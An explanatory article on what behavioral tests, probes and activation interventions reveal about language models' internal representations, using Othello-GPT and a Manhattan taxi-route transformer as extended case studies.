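# What prompting alone can and cannot show about a language model's internal representations

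## How answers, probes and interventions bear on what is inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It does this through billions of arithmetic operations that nobody wrote by hand. Training adjusted the network's numbers until its predictions improved, so researchers have to find out what a trained model contains. A model that gives correct directions across a city may contain something like a map, or it may contain many memorized routes. A model that outputs "I am not sure" may be drawing on some internal measure of uncertainty, or only on phrases common in its training text.

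Prompting alone means sending a model inputs and reading only its outputs, either the text or the probabilities behind the text. This provides behavioral evidence, which is the easiest kind to collect. Researchers can also look inside the network. They can train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from the network's internal numbers, or carry out a causal intervention, which changes those numbers during a run to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. An internal state is a representation of something if it carries information about that thing and the model uses it as such, and the second condition is usually the harder one to establish.

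### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works through a text in layers. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that training has attached to it. From there, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in a survey of the field, every layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream. If x is the total on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

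x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and passes x″ on. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at "in" can pick up something from the vector at "Colosseum". The feed-forward step works on each position separately, and researchers often describe it as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the vector calls up associated content. OLMo 3 32B, the open model that Rubin, Timmel and colleagues study in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), has 64 such layers, and each of its residual-stream vectors has 5,120 numbers. The vectors that a network computes on the way from input to output are its activations.

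After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: token i, with logit zᵢ, gets

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A model that has learned the fact gives "Rome" a high probability. The software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The visible answer is therefore a series of tokens, each picked from a distribution that greatly compresses the activations that produced it.

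### What each level of access can test

How much a researcher can see of what is inside a model depends mostly on who owns the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses them to classify the options for outside evaluators. Black-box access covers queries and outputs, grey-box access adds log-probabilities, logits and a view of some activations, and white-box access includes the ability to change internal states. For questions about representation, it helps to divide access by what a researcher can read or alter.

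| Access | What the researcher gets | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sampled answers | Whether the answers are right, how often, and under which wordings |
| Token probabilities | Scores for some or all possible next tokens | Which of several answers the model favors and by how much, including answers it never outputs |
| Activations, to read | The vectors inside the network | Whether a probe can recover a given property from them |
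| Activations, to change | The same vectors, with the power to overwrite them or add to them | Whether a given internal state affects the output |

Token probabilities add more to the text than one might expect. An evaluator who has them can estimate performance directly instead of sampling repeatedly, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They can also carry information that the text omits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of simple shapes to models that accept images. They asked whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was in the picture, and requested a one-word reply, which carries a single bit. Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colors of objects that no question had mentioned. The two logits for "yes" and "no" mostly carried information relevant to the answer, such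 as how much visual noise the researchers had added. As the researchers gave the probes more of the top logits, the probes could also recover the sphere's size and material, though the question had named neither. Many commercial interfaces expose the top 20 logits, so a study that records only the text discards evidence available in the output.

### Same answers, different mechanisms

Different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so even a complete record of outputs may not reveal the mechanism. This problem is called underdetermination. Suppose two programs answer every sum of two one-digit numbers. One looks up each answer in a table of 100 stored entries, so given 7 and 5 it fetches "12". The other adds the digits and carries a one when the total reaches ten. Both give the same answers to all 100 questions, so no one can tell from a transcript which program produced it.

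Asking for 12 + 7 would distinguish these two programs, since the table has no such entry, but a table of 10,000 entries would cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and again give the same answers as the adding program for those pairs. Changing the programs' internals works better. Overwriting the table's entry for 7 + 5 changes exactly one answer, while disabling the carry in the adding program makes all 45 answers with a total of ten or more wrong. Reading the internal states without changing them is less decisive. A probe for "the total is ten or more" would succeed on both programs, because the entry that the table fetches already contains the total. Outputs can determine internal structure in some cases, given assumptions about which mechanisms are possible, but the 100 answers do not supply those assumptions.

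In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme lookup table to argue against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. That idea refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's contributions make sense. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B, C. Its replies are always sensible, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any intelligence in the replies is the programmers'. He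 concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he called psychologism. He did not think the processing had to resemble ours, and he argued that it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians merely because their minds worked differently.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table, and Block himself estimated how large it would be. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful and an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, the table would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply works against a definition, but the table's size matters when the question is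 what an actual language model does. A model with 32 billion parameters cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, so fluent open-ended conversation does rule out the pure table.

It rules out little else. Block described a hybrid that combines a modest store of prepared conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which matched key words and turned "me" into "you". He also considered amending the definition of intelligence to require sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search, and observed that anyone who adopts this definition has already put a condition on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. That disagreement is about what deserves the word "intelligent", and it does not affect the case of the two adding programs.

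### How researchers read and change activations

To test whether a model's activations separate European cities from Asian ones, researchers write several hundred sentences that name a city and label each sentence with the continent. They run the sentences through the model and save the activation vector h at one layer and one position. Then they train a linear classifier, called a probe, which scores each label using Wh + b. Training adjusts only W and b, not the model's weights. They test the probe on held-out sentences. If the property is a number, such as latitude, they use a linear regression instead. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) describes the same sequence, and adds that simple probes test whether a property is linearly accessible, while more complex ones can detect relationships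 spread across the activations in less direct ways. A good probing study also trains a probe on shuffled labels, to see what accuracy the method reaches when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

Activation patching is an intervention. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen point, such as the output of one feed-forward step, overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
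3. Measure how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If a patch at one point makes "Paris" much more likely, the activations there carry the information about which landmark the prompt mentions, and the rest of the network uses it. The two prompts have the same language, grammar and kind of fact to be recalled, so the experiment does not show which parts of the network handle those.

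The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Copying activations from a run that shows some behavior into a run that lacks it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies in the other direction and tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the output depends on components A and B together, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but breaking A has no effect because B still produces the answer. Transformers contain backup components like this, so a null result from noising does not show that a component is unused.

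Steering adds to activations instead of replacing them. Rubin and colleagues give a compact recipe. To get a vector for a concept, run the model on "Here is a word:" followed by the concept's name, and average the activations over the tokens of that word at a chosen layer. Subtract the same average taken over 99 other words, so that what all words have in common drops out, and scale the result to length one. The outcome is a steering vector v. During a later run, change the activations at that layer by the rule

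h ← h + α·r·v,

where r is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and α sets the strength. With α = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation. Adding such a vector can push a model's output toward the concept with no retraining, which shows that the direction has influence when someone adds to it. Whether the model relies on that direction in an ordinary run is harder to establish, and probes and interventions each have ways of misleading.

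### Decodable, used, reportable

These tools let us distinguish three claims that studies often conflate. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the information if it affects the output. The model can report the information if it can accurately answer a question about it.

Rubin and colleagues compared what a linear probe could decode from a model's activations with what the model reported. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They took the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit as its answer. On the same trials, the probe predicted the altered sentence from activations at the last token. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance, so the activations contained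 linearly decodable information that the model's answers did not reveal. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

Two further results complicate the explanation that the model has hidden knowledge. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels, so some decodable information comes from the architecture rather than from training. And when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A poor answer under one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report something. Most comparisons of this kind also favor the probe. Here each probe learned from 288 labeled trials, while the model answered without any examples.

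Da Ros and colleagues found a similar gap on more ordinary material. They asked five open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, for features of optimization problems, and trained probes to predict the same features. The models did poorly on features that require structured computation, though the probes recovered part of that information. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

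Whether a model uses the information a probe can decode is harder to measure. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739 (chance was about 0.02) on trials where the model had output a wrong one. The paper describes such information as present but not used. Decodable information can also make up only a small part of a model's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the usual procedure and measured how much each property helps to reconstruct the activations. In a model tuned for speech recognition, a probe could identify the speaker from the top layers with better than baseline accuracy, but speaker identity contributed very little to the reconstruction.

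*From Representation to Readout* (2026) scores decodable and used information separately. It measures decodable information by comparing a probe's error in predicting the next token with the error of a baseline that has no access to the activations. It measures used information by passing the same activations through the model's own unembedding and calculating how much they reveal about that token. Where the probe does better, the layer holds information that the output does not yet express. "Used" here means readable by the model's own last step, so showing that a state affects the answer still requires changing that state.

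### What people get wrong about themselves

A self-report is what a model outputs about its own states, knowledge or processes. Using self-reports in place of probes and interventions is risky, and psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

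In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, passersby in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly. In another study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answer, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given that answer, students offered reasons like "My mother uses Tide". Nisbett and Wilson also described Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When Maier casually set one cord swinging, subjects who had been stuck typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds,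 yet fewer than a third credited the hint, and those who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that one.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. These explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. A plausible self-report that does not depend on the state it describes is a confabulation, and one of their studies suggests a way to look for it. Students read a passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it reported that it increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same pattern of effects. If people who lack an experience give the same account as people who had it, the account provides no evidence of privileged access,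 meaning information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs would lack.

The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and some may have been right that another cause mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that subjects' guesses about what the experimenter wanted could account for the data. In 1984 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as a rich source of data, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* places them at the opposite end of the debate from Nisbett and Wilson. The evidence still supports a narrower but useful claim, that a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation of their own behavior that is wrong about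 the causes, and may not notice.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined tests in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have computed from its activations. Classifiers given only the input text did as well as the model, so success on such a test gives no reason to credit the model with privileged access to its activations. Singh and colleagues also argue that even privileged access would not amount to introspection in the strong sense, because every computation in a language model runs on its activations, including judging whether a film review is favorable. Strong introspection would need a separate process that takes the model's own computation as its object, and in their view outputs alone cannot establish that one exists.

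## Legal moves in Othello and the board inside the model

Claims about what a language model represents are hard to check when nobody can write down the true state of the world its training text describes. Board games avoid this problem. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on Othello games, where a short program can compute the board after any sequence of moves.

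In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color.

Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and residual-stream vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square outside the center. Its only training task was to predict the next square in 20 million games of random legal play, each written as a list such as E3, D3, C4. The lists contain no description of the board, the two colors or the rules. On new games, the model's most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

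The model looks a little worse when judged by its token probabilities. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows over a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A test that records only the top move misses nearly all of this probability.

### What legal moves leave open

The model might have memorized games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data without games that open at C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

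Shallow rules are harder to exclude. A legal move is always next to an occupied square. Corners cannot be legal in the first few moves, and late in the game most empty squares are likely to be legal. A model that combined thousands of such regularities might predict legal moves very well without any internal state that corresponds to the board.

As with the two adding programs, correct answers do not show whether the model represents the board internally. Kenneth Li's essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), compares the model to a crow that overhears Othello games and begins to call out legal moves itself. One of the players then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. The experiments on Othello-GPT likewise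 look for a representation of the board inside the model, then alter it to see whether the model's moves change to match.

### Reading the board and flipping a disc

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. It is easy to tell from the list of moves whether a square is occupied, but its color depends on every later capture. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, brought the error rate down to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the random network.

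Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, objects that the activations might hold only a compressed copy of the moves, and that a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from them, even if the model had not. The poor result on the random network is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because training could make the moves easier to extract without creating a representation of the board.

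The researchers therefore changed the board that the probe reads. They picked a disc, chose a new color for it, and adjusted the activation vector x in small steps,

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and α sets the size of a step. The model's weights and the list of moves stayed the same. They edited the last position at several successive layers, because later layers still receive information about the old board from elsewhere in the network. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back.

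The legal moves in a very early position are easy to work out by hand. Othello starts with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. Black plays E3, which traps E4 between E3 and E5 and turns it black. White's only disc is now on D5, and White's legal moves are D3, F3 and F5. F3 is legal because the black disc on E4 lies on the diagonal between F3 and D5.

If we now edit the activations so that the probe reads E4 as white, F3 no longer traps anything. But the white disc on E4 makes three other moves legal, since C4 traps D4, E2 traps E3, and E6 traps E5. A model that relies on the board should stop predicting F3 and start predicting C4, E2 and E6, while still predicting D3 and F5, even though its input is still the single move E3. No real game reaches the edited board, because Black's first move always turns a disc.

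Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result on unreachable boards is stronger evidence, because statistics about move sequences give no reason to expect correct moves on a board that no sequence produces.

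### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled every square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly.

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
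|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common label for that square and move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The gap arises because no linear function of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can separate black discs from white ones. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when s·t = 1. Suppose a linear score a·s + b·t + c were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The scores of the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores of the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative, which is a contradiction. A probe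 with a hidden layer can compute the product s·t, which is probably how the nonlinear probes succeeded.

In the worked position White is about to move, so turning E4 white means changing it from "theirs" to "mine". Nanda and colleagues made such changes by adding one vector, the probe's "mine" direction for that square, to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the more elaborate gradient method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

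Mitchell was unimpressed by the original study but found this one much more convincing, because a linear probe is too weak to work out the board by itself. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the linear encoding also holds up against a baseline that ignores flips.

A negative probing result can mislead when the probe uses the wrong labels. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the model had no simple encoding of the board. Black and white are the natural labels for a person, but the model predicts moves for both sides, and for that task it matters only which discs belong to the player about to move.

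### A board built from local rules

None of this explains how the model gets from a list of moves to a board. Mitchell describes a 2024 project in which student researchers looked at individual neurons and found many narrow rules. One neuron responds when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is often correct, because the opponent of the player about to move has just played A4 and may well have captured that line. But the rule ignores the colors on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that the model combines a great many such rules and has no compact procedure for updating the board.

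Mitchell holds that a world model should be causal, relevant to the task, abstract, and efficient to use. The edits show that the board encoding is causal and relevant. Mitchell argues that if the conjecture is right, the encoding is neither abstract nor efficient and could not adapt to a 10×10 board. Quanta Magazine used the same example in 2025 and compared it to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, since researchers look for a coherent Othello board and find disconnected pieces.

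The elephant comparison fits how Othello-GPT calculates the board better than it fits the resulting representation. Linear probes recover nearly the whole board, and the directions that encode it share a common structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that must build the direction for "E4 is mine" from one vector for the square and one for the occupant. The probe reached 99% accuracy with fewer than 60% of the parameters of the ordinary linear probes, and edits made through it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

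The architecture also makes local rules likely. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that did this would need about as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to compute the effects of up to 59 moves mostly in parallel. The heuristics are therefore better understood as how the model builds its board than as evidence that it has none.

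The objection is stronger for unusual inputs. The edits to unreachable boards show that the later layers can turn a strange board into the right moves, but they do not test whether the earlier rules would compute the right board from a strange sequence, because the edits override the output of those rules. Training also matters. Cao and colleagues recount earlier work in which a version of the model trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board.

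The model seems to use both shortcuts and an internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found positions from about move 30 onward where the correct legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the correct board, and these became more common toward the end of the game. Yet editing the board in such late positions still worked, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. This combination would have been hard to detect from the model's outputs alone.

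### Several games in one model

All of this concerns a single game with fixed rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers of the same size on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move that traps a long row of discs flips only the two at the ends. Many move sequences are legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards in each.

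A model trained on both games used largely the same encoding of the board for each. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another pair, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The two games' probe directions looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation per layer brought their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. The shared structure therefore does not depend on the particular tokens.

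The first model relied on a small circuit in its fourth and fifth layers to handle sequences that fit both sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues measured how the model divided probability between the two games on moves legal in only one of them. Ordinary Othello's share was normally 0.48, and steering the circuit shifted it to 0.68 or 0.01, depending on the direction. Disabling the circuit reduced the total probability of valid moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it made moves valid only in the wrong game about a hundred times more likely, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An average legality score would give little indication of this failure. A researcher using behavioral tests would have to know or guess the rare inputs on which the two games' rules differ, and test those.

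When a sequence of moves fits two games, the model sometimes in effect represents the board of only one. In a third variant, captured discs disappear from the board, and random games soon stop looking like ordinary Othello. On the rare longer sequences that fit both games, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate and a probe for the variant's board about 67%.

### From a board to an understanding of the world

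In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) accepts that the experiments show the model represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but argues that they do not show it can acquire such a representation for a new game.

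The argument rests on a case in which two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so both can find routes that nobody has asked for before. Both then receive reports that fully describe a different set of connections among the places. One draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps the old one. No number of questions about the old map could have revealed this difference.

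The editing experiments do not show whether the finished Othello-GPT could infer another game's rules from examples. Training produced a board representation, but that is evidence about the training process, which has ended by the time someone uses the model. MetaOthello does not answer this question either, because its models were trained on millions of games of every variant they could play. Ng did not claim that Othello-GPT could discover new games, and Wu does not say he did, but readers may assume it has this ability when they see the term "world model".

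*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and credits the model with an internal model of the rules as well as the board. The evidence is weaker for the rules than for the board. Success on unreachable boards suggests that the later layers apply the legality rule quite generally, but a system can follow a rule without representing it internally. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves made out of turn. So far, this shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. The counterpart of flipping a disc would be to push the activations toward one kind of violation and see whether the model starts making it. Cao and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

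## The Manhattan taxi model: failed routes and an accurate map

Othello-GPT's legal moves did not settle whether it represented the board internally. A model's mistakes can also be inconclusive about what it represents, as happened with models trained on taxi directions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded from the outputs that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Two years later, other researchers examined the internals of one of these models and found that it represented nearly every intersection.

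### Routes as a language

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A training example lists an origin, a destination, the moves between them (N, NW, E and so on) and a token that ends the ride, but no coordinates.

Vafa and colleagues built three datasets. "Shortest paths" contains the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014. "Noisy shortest paths" adds random delays to the streets, as traffic would, so the same trip can take different routes. "Random walks" contains 91 million routes, each made of 3 to 100 random moves.

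All the models did well by the usual standards. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal, and the shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

### Why legal next moves prove little

The street map is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning it has a finite number of states and each token leads from one state to exactly one other. Each state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-token predictions are exactly right after every possible sequence accepts the same routes as the map. But a model whose predictions are right 99% of the time does not necessarily have a nearly accurate map.

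Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. Suppose the columns are 1,000 spaces high, and a "model" picks a column at random without any information about the board. Its move is illegal only if that column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so (1000/1001)⁷ of all possible boards, or 99.3%, have no full column and allow every move. The random model would therefore get a nearly perfect score for choosing legal next moves.

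The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some sequence of tokens is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may have to be long. For example, if column 3 has two free spaces on one board and one on another, the move 3 is legal on both, but the sequence 3, 3 is legal only on the first. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of sequences that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and whose shorter beginnings are all legal from both.

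### Compression and distinction

To turn this into a score, take two states q₁ and q₂, and a sequence of moves that leads to each, s₁ and s₂. Let L(q) be the continuations that are legal from state q, and let M(s) be the continuations that the model accepts after sequence s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. Call the true boundary B(q₁, q₂), and the model's own boundary, which has the same definition with M in place of L, B*(s₁, s₂). Then

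recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B*(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B*(s₁, s₂)|

where X \ Y means everything in X that is not in Y. Recall is the share of real differences between the two states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The random Connect-4 model has a recall of 0, since it accepts the same moves on every board.

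The distinction test applies both scores to pairs of different states. The compression test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both routes and 0 otherwise. Because checking every continuation would take far too long, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the model accepted them after the other. If the model gave any token in these continuations a probability below 1%, the pair scored 0. Both tests require token probabilities but no access to activations.

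| Training data | Top move is legal | Probe reads the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walks model could tell different states apart but failed half the compression pairs. The exact scores depend on the 1% cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a million, its compression score rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11. None of the cutoffs the researchers tried gave it high scores on every metric.

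Othello-GPT did well on these metrics when trained on random games. It scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction scores, which fits the evidence from editing its internal representation of the board. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, although both versions' top moves were nearly always legal.

### A map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the random-walks model's outputs implied. They placed the intersections at their true locations and had the model produce 6,400 routes between randomly chosen pairs. Their algorithm drew the real street when a move was legal. Otherwise, it added a false street of up to half a mile, choosing the one that fit as many of the following moves as possible. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

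Vafa and colleagues rejected the explanation that the model had the right map and just made a few mistakes. They took correct routes, changed moves at random at the model's own error rate, and used the same algorithm to reconstruct a map. This map was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the model's routes.

Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. When they replaced 1% of moves at random, the shortest-paths model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walks model was much more robust. It still produced 74% valid routes when they replaced three quarters of its moves at random, and 51% when they used the legal moves it had ranked lowest. They blamed these failures on incoherent maps.

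### Intersections, streets and a compass

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walks model, which has 48 layers and residual-stream vectors of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the activation vectors from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction u per intersection. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

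That alone adds little to the 0.99 that the original probe had already scored. The stronger evidence comes from an edit that Beckmann and colleagues call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just west of its destination, so that it should go east. Another intersection, T, lies just north of the destination, and a taxi there should go south. At layer 11 they changed the activations by the rule

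h ← h + 1.5·u_T − 1.5·u_X

and left the prompt as it was. If the model relies on this encoding of its position, its next move should change from east to south. In 200 scenes of this kind, the model chose the right move for T 93.0% of the time. Without the edit it never did, and with the directions of random intersections it did so 8.0% of the time. Across the 4,202 intersections that allowed the test, the edit worked in most scenes for 94.0%.

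A map also needs to show how streets connect intersections. When the researchers passed an intersection's average vector through the model's output layer, the result matched its exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. Because legal moves don't show which intersection each street leads to, the researchers also added an intersection's direction to the activations of an otherwise neutral prompt, supplied a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most in response. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. Probes trained on ordinary rides predicted the next intersection correctly for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

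To reach a destination, the model needs the direction of the destination as well as the legal turns. It uses a two-dimensional plane in its activations, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, that encodes this direction with a median error of 18.1°. Removing the compass left over 99% of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. A ride can therefore fail because of a faulty compass, even when the map is accurate.

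### Losing the place on an accurate map

The model has directions for 4,516 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among those directions lies in 244 dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activations that point toward one intersection also point partly toward others. This overlap is called superposition. On a normal ride, the signal for the true intersection is much stronger than the rest. If that signal weakens or noise builds up, another intersection can become the most active, and the model may output a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

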